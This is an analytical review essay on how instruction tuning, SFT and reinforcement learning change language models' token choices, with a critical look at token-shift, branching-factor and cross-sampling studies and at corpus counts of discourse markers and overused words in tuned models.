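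The SFT percentages are close to those for the Llama-2 pair, but the words are very different. Frequently shifted tokens after SFT included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm", "grid", "input" and "output", none of which is a greeting or a discourse marker. Much of the difference arises because the "base" models in this study (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) had already been through instruction tuning or similar training. They already answered like assistants, so there was less reason for a word such as "Here" to shift. The shifted words reflect the new training data, which was about grids, sequences and operations.

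A figure of 5 to 8 percent measures how often the new model chooses a token outside the old model's top three, whatever the reason. Continued pretraining on new subject matter can produce similar percentages, so such a figure can't establish that a change is stylistic.

After GRPO, the shifted words included "count", "sum", "total", "operation", "constant" and "determined". The researchers interpret this as a targeted change to reasoning, but think SFT also taught the model the surface style of its training data. The percentages differ greatly, but the interpretation of the words is less certain. "Sequence" and "algorithm" could be as important to a solution as "operation", and the GRPO list also contains "original", "real" and "critical", which have no obvious connection to calculation. Like Lin and colleagues, the researchers show frequent words but don't count them by type. They also don't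 state which of their three models the percentages describe.

### Why reinforcement learning may shift fewer tokens

GRPO trains a model on its own replies. A token that the model would almost never choose in some context will rarely appear in those replies, so training has few chances to reward it. SFT makes each token of the supplied solution more probable, including tokens the model would hardly ever have written, so it can more directly move a token from a low rank to first place.

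In *The Imitation Game*, SFT ran for about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while GRPO ran for 190 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁶, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The percentages therefore reflect these settings as well as the training method. A longer GRPO run with a higher learning rate might have shifted more tokens.

The share of tokens that training shifts is a poor guide to how much a model improves. GRPO shifted fewer tokens than SFT but raised Qwen3-4B's scores more. The model's average mathematics score rose from 64.2 to 65.0 after SFT and to 69.0 after GRPO. Its general reasoning average rose from 58.9 to 61.6 after SFT and to 62.7 after GRPO. The DeepSeek model, however, gained more in general reasoning from SFT.

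*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the same contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT. Its researchers compared how reasoning-tuned models perform on mathematics, other reasoning tasks and tasks that need little reasoning. They also used reinforcement learning to train their own model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B, on 47,000 mathematics examples. From an analysis of token distributions, they concluded that reinforcement learning adjusts "only a handful of task-relevant tokens", while SFT disturbs many irrelevant ones.

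Two other findings in that study fit this conclusion. The models' internal representations moved less under reinforcement learning than under SFT, particularly on tasks that need little reasoning. SFT also often lowered scores on those tasks, while models trained with reinforcement learning improved on them. The small shift after GRPO is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one dataset. Meng and colleagues' JS measurements are also consistent with this, since RLVR left most positions almost unchanged. But calling a token "task-relevant" or "stylistic" is a judgement.

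### Changes come at different points in mathematical solutions

Huang and colleagues used base rank to find where shifted tokens occur in solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They compared ordinary GRPO with their variant, ICPO, in which one of the eight replies to each problem may come from a prompt that includes a worked example. They plot the results by position in the solution and don't give an overall percentage.

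Under GRPO, the share of shifted tokens stayed fairly steady for the first 60 percent of the solution and then fell steeply. Under ICPO, it fell more slowly. In the chat replies, by contrast, the gap between the models was largest in the opening tokens. A reasoning model may benefit less from a new opening than from different choices while it works through the problem.

Huang and colleagues describe the late fall under GRPO as "exploration collapse", meaning that the model returns to what its starting version would have written. A simpler possibility is that both versions can easily predict the final part of a solution, because it often restates a result the model has already reached and the prompt asks for the answer in a fixed format. The slower fall with ICPO suggests a real difference between the training methods, but it doesn't show that the extra shifted tokens were useful.

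### Instruction data in pretraining

A small shift is hard to interpret if the base model has already seen many examples of assistants answering questions. Developers may include instructions and responses in the pretraining data on purpose. Web pages collected in recent years also contain replies copied from chatbots. Either source would teach a base model some of an assistant's habits before instruction tuning begins.

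The measured shift would then shrink even if the tuning stayed the same. Suppose that one base model ranks "Here" eighth at the start of a reply, while another, trained on many chatbot answers, ranks it first. After the same tuning, both write "Here", but the position counts as shifted for the first model and unshifted for the second.

Lin and colleagues state that their base models had not been tuned on any instruction or preference data. This rules out a separate tuning stage, but the pretraining text could still have contained question-and-answer material. Such material is probably a bigger problem for newer models. In one test, the Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base solved 67.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems before any further training. A model that usually responded to a question with more questions couldn't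 have done so. These results show that a model labelled "base" may already be able to answer questions. They don't prove that the developers added instruction data, since ordinary worked solutions might have the same effect.

If developers move instruction data from tuning to pretraining, a comparison of base and tuned models will appear to support the superficial alignment hypothesis more strongly, even though the model may have learned to follow instructions from the same examples, only earlier.

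On the other hand, if developers now use longer and more varied tuning, the tuned model may move further from its base, so it is unclear whether a current pair would show more or less than the 2023 figure of 5 to 7 percent. Neither *The Imitation Game* nor the curve from Huang and colleagues settles this, because both measure the effect of additional reasoning training, not the whole step from a pretrained model to a chat assistant.

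Researchers could test the effect of instruction data directly by pretraining two small models on the same text, adding instruction data to only one, and then tuning both in the same way. With less compute, they could compare several existing base models whose developers have published the pretraining data. In either case, it would help to report how often each base model answers a plain question before tuning.

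### Closed models

Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model if its developer hasn't released the base version. To sort positions into the three rank classes, a researcher needs only one thing from the tuned model, the text of its greedy reply, which a commercial service may be able to supply. The researcher must then feed that exact text to the base model and see at least its three most probable tokens at every position. Calculating KL or JS divergence requires the probabilities from both models.

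Lin and colleagues included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they compared the quality of replies, but their token comparison covers only models with public base versions. A GPT-4 reply could be replayed through Llama-2, but the disagreements would then reflect both tuning and differences in pretraining data, model size and design. Only the developer, or someone given access by the developer, can separate these effects.

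## Do the few changed tokens decide the rest of the answer?

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar. The tuned model gives a 200-token reply that begins with "No", while the base model would have begun with "Yes". When the base model predicts each next token in the tuned model's reply, its top choice may match every token after "No", because it is predicting from text that already contains that answer. Only one position in 200, or 0.5 percent, would then count as shifted, although the two models would have given opposite advice. If tuning had only added "Sure!" to the start of an otherwise identical reply, the percentage would be about the same, but the advice would not have changed.

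The share of shifted positions therefore doesn't measure how much the answer changed. To measure that, researchers have to change some tokens and let a model write the rest.

### How quickly small differences add up

Between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 7.8 percent of token positions are shifted, or about 16 in a 200-token reply. If every position had the same independent chance of being shifted, the probability of a 50-token run with no shifted positions would be 0.922⁵⁰, or about 1.7 percent. Under greedy decoding, the two models would choose different tokens at 22.3 percent of positions, so the probability of ten matching tokens in a row would be about 8 percent. A base model writing alone would probably diverge from the tuned model's wording within the first sentence.

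However, shifts cluster near the start of a reply, so the positions aren't independent. Suppose that 10 of the 16 shifts fall in the first 50 tokens and the other 6 in the remaining 150. The shift rate is then 20 percent in the first part and 4 percent in the second. If we treat positions within each part as independent, the first 50 tokens contain no shifts in about one in 70,000 replies, while a run of 50 later tokens contains none 13 percent of the time. Clustering makes long stretches without a shift more common late in a reply, but it also puts more shifts early, where they can affect the most remaining text.

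This arithmetic counts only the opportunities for two replies to diverge. They can diverge at the second word and still give the same facts in the same order.

### Why later agreement is hard to interpret

The replay method has a serious weakness for this question because the base model continues text that the tuned model began. Some of its later agreement with the tuned model therefore comes from imitating that beginning.

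In Lin and colleagues' example, the base model answers fluently after the prefix "Thank you for asking! The". They take this as a sign that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a trigger to use it. But the base model would seldom have written that prefix itself, so the example also shows how much the answer depends on its opening. Both interpretations can be true, since a model may have the knowledge to answer and still rarely use it unprompted.

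*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of an opening on reasoning by giving the base model the first *n* tokens of solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning and letting it finish. The base model's performance improved significantly. An opening can therefore change what comes later, but the first tokens of a solution may also contain part of the working, in which case the base model received some of the answer along with the style.

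*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reversed the replay. The base model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems by greedy decoding, and the researchers recorded the reinforcement-learning version's top choice of token at each position. Disagreements were still sparse across four pairs of models. At those positions, the trained model's choice had an average rank of about 2 in the base model's predictions, and the base model's entropy was 5 to 12 times higher than elsewhere. So for these models, the high agreement isn't just a result of replaying the trained model's text. However, agreement in the reversed test may partly result from replaying the base model's text. The test also covers only mathematics, where both models write worked solutions, so the result may not carry over to chat replies.

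### Tuning narrows the range of continuations

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, approached the problem by measuring how many ways a reply could plausibly continue. They use a branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

BF = exp(H(reply) / N)

Here H(reply) is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole replies and N is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. The estimates come from sampling 50 replies to each prompt, mainly from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models.

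Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a reply, the branching factor could fall much further, from about 12 to 1.2, which leaves a tuned model's first few words close to fixed. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 249,000 equally likely openings (12⁵) and the tuned model about 2.5 (1.2⁵).

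The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply went on, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which gave the models no task. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's own output with random ones and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally declined again as the model wrote new text. This happened in both base and tuned models, although the curve for one tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was too noisy to interpret with confidence. They conclude that models narrow their predictions as they condition on their own output, and that tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early fall steeper.

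This general narrowing may therefore partly explain why Llama-2 and its chat version differ less later in a reply. The replay curve alone isn't enough to separate this effect from Llama-2's imitation of an assistant's opening.

### Inserting a few words from a tuned model

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning leads a model to produce stylistic tokens such as "Sure", and that even the base model has only a narrow set of continuations after such tokens. They tested this with a procedure from *Nudging*. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word, and then the base model continued.

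Most of the insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly on just-eval-instruct prompts. It fell more slowly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but still fell substantially. These results are easier to interpret because the tuned model was small and probably had little knowledge that the 70B model lacked.

The experiment is an intervention, and it supports the idea that a few words can bring a base model's uncertainty into a tuned model's range. It is weaker evidence that *stylistic* words do this. The rule selects positions where the base model is uncertain, whatever the word's function, so an inserted word could be "Sure" or the first word of the answer. The branching factor also tends to fall without any insertion. A stricter test would insert the base model's own top choice or a neutral word at the same positions and compare the size of the drop.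 A low branching factor also doesn't show that the replies are good, since a model that always repeated the question would have a very low one.

Another of the team's results is harder to interpret. They cut off a reasoning model's answers to MMLU questions after the 25th or the 200th token and sampled a new continuation from the same model. Accuracy dropped, which they interpret as a sign that the model was already committed to a path. But the model had sampled the prefix itself, so a new continuation should be correct as often, on average, as the original. The drop may instead be due to some other feature of the set-up, such as how the team chose the original answers.

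Both main stages of tuning contribute to the narrowing. OLMo-2's developers released their models from before and after each stage, so Yang and colleagues could compare SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On story writing, SFT reduced the 7B model's branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. For the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT.

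### Reinforcement learning leaves most predictions alone

The most thorough causal evidence comes from reasoning models. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RLVR, sampling 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original model was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO version and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL.

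The gap between the two recipes probably reflects how much each lets the model change. Reinforcement learning of this type limits how much a single update can gain from making a token more probable. DAPO raises that limit and drops the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. To isolate the effect of the limit, Meng and colleagues trained a 7B model twice with DAPO, once with the limit set at a 28 percent increase in a token's probability and once at the standard 20 percent. Training with the standard limit changed fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger.

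Average divergence was highest at the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose a little near the end. The team links the late rise to the format of the final answer and to when the model stops. Individual solutions were much less regular than the average, with large divergences scattered throughout.

The words that appear most often at high-divergence positions are a poor guide to what changed, because a very common word can rank high even if it seldom shifts. "The" was among the most frequent, yet the two models barely differed at most of its occurrences. If "the" occurred 10,000 times and the models diverged sharply at only 3 percent of those positions, it would still be counted 300 times. The importance of a changed word depends on its context. After "First, consider", the choice between "the" and "each" might lead to two different solutions, while in most sentences "the"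 is just the obvious next word.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more of the reply

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce sparse changes. Meng and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 solutions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This version had many more positions with high divergence than the DAPO version. The divergence was again higher near the start, but it stayed elevated throughout the response. SFT also more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three, including some with very low probability under the base model.

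In a separate comparison, the team trained models by both methods with the same amount of data and the same number of steps, and measured how far the weights had moved:

σ = Σ|W_before − W_after| / (Σ|W_before| + Σ|W_after|)

For Qwen2.5-32B, σ was 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the values were 0.00136 and 0.00944. SFT therefore moved the weights about 2.4 times as far in the larger model and 7 times as far in the smaller one.

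Part of the contrast may come from the training text, since this SFT run used another model's solutions. SFT on solutions closer to what the base model would have written might change fewer tokens. Ordinary chat tuning usually involves responses written by people or other models, so in this respect it is closer to this SFT run than to RLVR.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether the sparse changes matter, Meng and colleagues have two models write one solution, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model writes by default. Wherever the JS divergence between the base model and the RLVR model exceeds a threshold, the RLVR model supplies the next token, and the base model continues from the new text. In the reverse direction, the RLVR model writes by default and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions.

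The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The shares and numbers are averages per solution and leave out swaps in which both models produced the same token.

| Problems | RLVR version | Direction | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 3.9% (38) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 5.0% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
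| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 1.5% (13) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.7% (31) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 6.5% (230) | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 9.9% (181) | 32% | under 4.5% |

With 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model, the base model roughly tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024 and matched the trained model. With 29 tokens from the base model, the SimpleRL model lost its whole advantage. The pattern was similar for Mistral-Small-24B, so it isn't confined to Qwen models. (The 7.8 percent for DAPO has nothing to do with the 7.8 percent of shifted positions in Llama-2's chat replies. One is a share of tokens swapped during generation and the other a share of ranks above 3.)

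The two directions together are much more convincing than either alone. The reverse result could mean that foreign tokens of any kind disrupt a solution, but disruption wouldn't explain why accuracy rose in the forward direction. Solutions also went wrong more often after the reverse swap even though the substituted base tokens were mostly plausible, and a human reader would often have considered the two candidates interchangeable.

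The team also capped the number of swaps and let the default model finish alone once the cap was reached. Accuracy changed gradually as the cap rose, with a measurable effect from the first few swaps, and no single token decided the result. Because the swaps always started at the beginning of the solution, these results can't show whether the same number of swaps made only in the second half would have worked as well.

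### What a small number of swaps does and doesn't show

It was certain in advance that enough swaps would recover the trained model's performance. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for KL divergence. If the rule swaps a token whenever KL(base ‖ RLVR) exceeds ε, then

KL(mixed solutions ‖ RLVR solutions) ≤ ε × (expected number of unswapped positions)

This is because the divergences at single positions add up to the divergence between whole solutions. A swapped position contributes nothing, because its token comes from the RLVR model, and an unswapped one contributes at most ε, the threshold for swapping. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 unswapped positions, the total is at most 1 nat. As ε approaches zero, the mixture becomes the RLVR model, so enough swaps were bound to work, but the experiment showed that few were needed.

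The choice of positions also mattered. When the team inserted DAPO tokens at random positions, accuracy improved only slowly. This control is not very demanding, because the two models agree at most positions and a random swap usually changes nothing. It shows that the gain isn't spread evenly over the text, but not that high divergence is the best way to choose among positions where the models disagree.

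The share of tokens swapped also understates how much help the base model received. The program ran both models at every position to decide where to swap, so the trained model helped choose the positions as well as supplying the tokens. A base model given good tokens but not told when to use them might gain much less.

Some of the replacement counts aren't tiny in absolute terms, such as the average of 280 for a DAPO solution. Small differences in accuracy also deserve little weight, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In the forward test on AIME 2025, the mixture scored over 14 percent and the SimpleRL model alone scored 12.7 percent. The team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures, but a gap this small could easily be chance.

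A later experiment with a simpler rule found much the same. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced the base model's token with the trained model's only where their most likely tokens differed, at about 4 percent of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent. The trained model scored 19.3 percent, so the replaced tokens recovered about 90 percent of the gain. The 90 percent figure is imprecise. The shares recovered on two halves of the problem set differed by 4.4 points, and the 95 percent interval for that difference ran from −32 to +41.

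The borrowed tokens made the base model's solutions almost twice as long. The base model alone wrote 3,248 tokens on average. With the borrowed tokens, its solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504, although it still produced 96 percent of the text itself. Some of the improvement may come from the extra length, which leaves more room to try another method or check a result.

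### Reasoning models diverge again at each new sentence

In chat replies, a tuned model and its base model agree more as the reply goes on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* found another pattern when it replayed solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, through models with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of positions where the first choice differed from that of a small base or instruction-tuned model fell to about 20 percent early in the response, then rose and stayed near 30 percent. For an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base, the share fell and stayed low.

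The disagreements were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, with the rate falling from about 40 to 15 percent over the first few tokens. Frequent words at these positions included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively". At each new sentence, the reasoning model can recheck its last step or change direction, and the earlier text doesn't lead an ordinary model to do the same. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following.

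The reasoning model had over twenty times as many parameters as the others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning training. A small reasoning model from the same family disagreed with the large one much less throughout, so size probably doesn't explain everything. But the small model had also learned from similar solutions, and shared phrasing would also produce agreement.

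Meng and colleagues compared models of equal size and saw no lasting rebound after RLVR, only a modest rise near the end. The difference may come from the training method. DeepSeek produced the 32B model by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and in Meng and colleagues' comparison, the SFT model's divergence stayed elevated through the whole response. If so, persistent disagreement is a sign that a model has learned another model's way of writing out its reasoning, and reasoning training in itself needn't cause it.

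The same researchers turned the sentence pattern into a decoding method. The large reasoning model starts each sentence and continues until its top choices match the small model's for several tokens in a row, and the small model then finishes the sentence. The small model also writes some whole sentences, chosen at random. On three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, the method kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance and cut theoretical computation by 30 to 50 percent. Sentence openings evidently have a strong influence on what follows. But the test doesn't isolate their effect, because the large model writes the entire sentence if the two models' top choices never match for long enough.

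*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) also found that the differences were concentrated in a few tokens. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B and a stronger reasoning model differed sharply on about 8 percent of the output tokens. Correcting the base model's output towards the reasoning model's made words related to planning 17 times as likely.

### The causal evidence is mostly about reinforcement learning

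In RLVR on mathematics, the few changed tokens largely decide the rest of the answer. Substituting the trained model's tokens at a small share of positions can raise a base model to the trained model's accuracy, and substituting the base model's tokens into the trained model's output removes that gain. A program can check the final answers, so nobody has to judge which reply is better.

Meng and colleagues ran cross-sampling only on their RLVR models, and none of these studies made the same swaps with an SFT model or a chat assistant. Because SFT changed many more positions, transferring an SFT model's gains would probably take more swaps. Similar percentages therefore don't justify applying the 4 to 8 percent from mathematics to the Llama-2 pair.

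There is less evidence for chat tuning. Lin and colleagues' prefix shows that a base model can continue from an assistant's opening, and in Yang and colleagues' test, the inserted words made later text less varied. Neither result measures how much of a chat model's usefulness comes from the shifted tokens, although other experiments with nudging compare benchmark scores.

A direct test would generate replies to ordinary requests with Llama-2, taking tokens from Llama-2-chat only at shifted positions. People could then rate the facts and the presentation separately, without knowing which model produced each reply. A second version could take only greetings, list openers and discourse markers from the chat model, using a list fixed beforehand. If those replies were as accurate and useful as the chat model's, stylistic tokens would be enough to produce the rest of the answer. If they were only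 more polite, the important changes would be among the other shifted tokens.

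## Do tuned models use more discourse markers than base models and people do?

To find out whether tuned models write "However" or "Here" more often than base models and people do, researchers count words in finished texts. Swapping tokens between models can't answer this, because it shows only how a few choices affect one reply. The word counts can differ from the results of the token comparison.

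Suppose a tuned model begins a ten-item list where its base model would have written a paragraph. The "1" may be the only shifted numeral, because the base model can predict the others once the list has started, but a word count would show ten extra numerals. If tuning instead changes where a model puts "However" but not how often it uses the word, the token comparison would show many shifts and the word count would show no change.

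When a model M samples its replies, the expected number of times it writes a token w is

count_M(w) = E_M[Σ_t P_M(w | x_t)]

where E_M is the average over M's own replies. The difference between the tuned and base models then has two parts:

count_tuned(w) − count_base(w) = E_tuned[Σ_t (P_tuned(w | x_t) − P_base(w | x_t))] + (E_tuned[Σ_t P_base(w | x_t)] − E_base[Σ_t P_base(w | x_t)])

The first part compares the two models in the same contexts, as the replay method does. The second part comes from the models writing different texts, and includes the later numerals in the list.

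If tuning mostly shifts stylistic tokens, a tuned model should use more discourse markers, openers and courtesies than its base model on the same prompts, while content words stay about as common. This implies nothing directly about people, but a base model imitates text that people wrote, so its use of these stylistic words should be closer to theirs than the tuned model's is.

### Counts of discourse markers proper

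Corpus studies of tuned models mostly cover vocabulary and grammar and give few figures for discourse markers. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and used the same prompt to ask both models to continue them. Each model wrote more than two million words. The discourse markers "firstly" and "secondly" were among the twenty words with the largest relative increase from the base model to the tuned one.

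*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) counts 24 features in 1,000 essays from each of 13 models and divides each feature's rate in a model's essays by its rate in a large corpus of human text. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both.

| Discourse marker | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Firstly" | Tuned against base (Juzek and Ward) | 119.2 against 2.4 per million words |
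| "Secondly" | Tuned against base (Juzek and Ward) | 103.4 against 6.1 per million words |
| "In conclusion" | 13 models against a human corpus (Mahapatra) | 50 times as often |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | As above | 3.3 times as often |
| "Furthermore", "moreover", "consequently", "nevertheless" and "thereby", counted together | As above | 0.8 times as often |
| "That being said" | As above | 0.07 times as often |

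The first two rows fit the stylistic account, but they cover one pair of small models and one kind of text. At 119 per million, "firstly" appears only about 260 times in nearly 10,000 continuations. Ranking words by percentage increase favours those that were almost absent before tuning, so a common marker such as "however" could gain many more occurrences than "firstly" and still miss the top twenty. Before counting, Juzek and Ward also had GPT-4o delete comments such as "Certainly, here is…" from the continuations. This step makes sense for a study of scientific vocabulary, but it removes the openers that Lin and colleagues found among the most frequently shifted tokens.

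The other rows are mixed and provide little evidence about tuning, because five of the 13 models are base models. One base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest rate of sentence-initial "However", at 8.1 times the corpus rate. The models wrote essays on topics such as remote work and climate change, while the corpus is a general mixture of documents. "In conclusion" would also be more common in people's essays on these topics than on the average web page, so the ratios don't show that models use it more than people do in the same task.

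People may use some linking words more than language models do. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that conjunctions were more typical of human scientific writing, and that models often simplified them or replaced them with more complex connectives. Replacing "but" with "nevertheless", for example, would make a text sound more formal without adding discourse markers. The study didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether tuning caused the difference.

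### "Delve" and other content words

The words that language models are best known for overusing are ordinary vocabulary, not discourse markers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than people did when writing abstracts, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". "This article delves into…" helps to frame a text, but the verb doesn't relate one statement to another, which Fraser's definition requires of a discourse marker. Mahapatra nevertheless classes "delve into", "navigate" and "robust" as discourse markers, so Mahapatra's claims about discourse markers are partly about ordinary vocabulary.

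The 21 words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which makes pretraining data an unlikely source, although OpenAI hasn't published what it used. Juzek and Ward then measured how well Llama-2-7b and its chat version predicted abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. Lower values mean better prediction:

| Text | Llama-2 base | Llama-2 chat |
|---|---|---|
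| Abstracts by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model predicted the two kinds of text about equally well, while the chat model predicted ChatGPT's better. This suggests that something in tuning causes the difference, but the averages cover every word in the abstracts, so the difference may not come from words like "delve".

In the later study's word counts, tuning moved the model away from human usage for hundreds of words. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more than the people who wrote the real second halves. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

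This fits poorly with a narrow version of the stylistic account. "Underscore" gained slightly more occurrences per million than "firstly", and most of the top twenty words are content words. Some are there for reasons unrelated to style. "Radar", for example, is there because a few abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on topic. But "underscore" often means the same as "show", so using it can change a sentence's tone without changing its claim. A broader definition of style would include "underscore", but would make "stylistic" harder to distinguish from "frequent in tuned text".

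### The role of preference training

The tuned version of Llama 3.2 went through both SFT and preference training (DPO), so the word counts can't show which of them made "nuanced" more frequent. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the more likely cause, on the grounds that nobody has linked the other steps to overused words. They hypothesize that raters slightly prefer replies with certain words and that training amplifies this preference.

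Two experiments tested this. In the 2024 experiment, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. They slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). "Delve" in the first sentence seemed to put people off, perhaps because they already associated it with chatbots.

For the second experiment, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other had few. They left out the best-known of these words, such as "delve". They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

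That test treats every rating as independent, although each participant could give up to twenty. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between items, and estimated the preference at 0.524 with z = 33.2. But that z value compares the share with zero, and it should be compared with one half. The standard error implied by the z value is about 0.016, which puts the share about 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 49 to 55 percent. The preference may be real, and even a small one could matter after many rounds of training, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The evidence also concerns the whole list of words, so it can't show whether raters like "firstly" in particular.

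Studies that compare tuned models only with people provide even weaker evidence about the cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the "Not X. Y" construction, in which a writer rejects one description to emphasise another. It says RLHF is probably the main source of the overuse, but describes this as an inference because it did not measure a base model.

### Grammar changes as well

Reinhart and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, made the most careful comparison of people, base models and tuned models. They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and podcast transcripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B) and compared each model's continuation with the real second passage. After they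 removed texts for which any model produced an unusable answer, 8,290 remained. They repeated the procedure with a second collection of 12,000 texts.

They counted 66 features from a scheme that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe how types of text differ. Tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. One GPT-4o sentence has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Tuned models also used nominalisations, nouns such as "destruction" that derive from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. The Llama base models were closer to the human rates for both. The tuned models strayed further even though they had been told to keep the style and tone of the passage, while the base models received only the passage.

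The base models still didn't write exactly like people. A classifier using the 66 features misclassified only 4.2 percent of all model texts as human. Base models wrote a third of the model texts, so even if all the errors were on base-model texts, the classifier misclassified only about one in eight of them.

One of the features, "and" at the beginning of a clause, is close to a discourse marker and can fall under Schiffrin's definition. The GPT-4o models used it less than people did, while all four Llama models, including the two base models, used it more. This looks like a difference between model families, with no common effect of tuning. The vocabulary results again concerned content words, such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie", which GPT-4o used at more than 100 times the human rate. The tuned Llama models also overused "continuation", because some of their replies began "Here is the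 continuation of the text". Reinhart and colleagues treat this as an artefact, but for the stylistic account it is a real example of how assistants open their replies.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also reports that essays written with language models had 50 percent fewer pronouns, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives than essays by people. This is evidence of an "AI style", but without a base model for comparison it doesn't show what tuning changed. People's writing also varies from passage to passage, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales each difference between models and people by the variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

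Tuning can change grammar a lot while shifting only a small share of tokens. After "Bryan,", for example, "leaning" may be the only shifted token in the clause. None of these studies ran its texts through a base model, so nobody has checked how often grammatical changes start with a single shifted token.

### Four pairs with no significant difference

Mahapatra comes to the opposite conclusion about tuning. The paper, a preprint by a single author, reports large departures from human text in 17 models, a total that includes four small ones trained to test a remedy. It then compares base and tuned versions in four pairs, using the average ratio over all the features:

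| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The results don't support Mahapatra's conclusion that "alignment training is not its cause", which rests on the lack of significant differences. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. In three of the four pairs, the average more than doubled.

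The geometric mean of the four changes is a 2.9-fold increase in the departure from human text. Treating the pairs as a random sample gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 17, so tuning might halve the departure or multiply it by 17. To show that the versions are practically the same, a study would need to set a margin in advance, such as 20 percent either way, and find that the whole interval falls within it.

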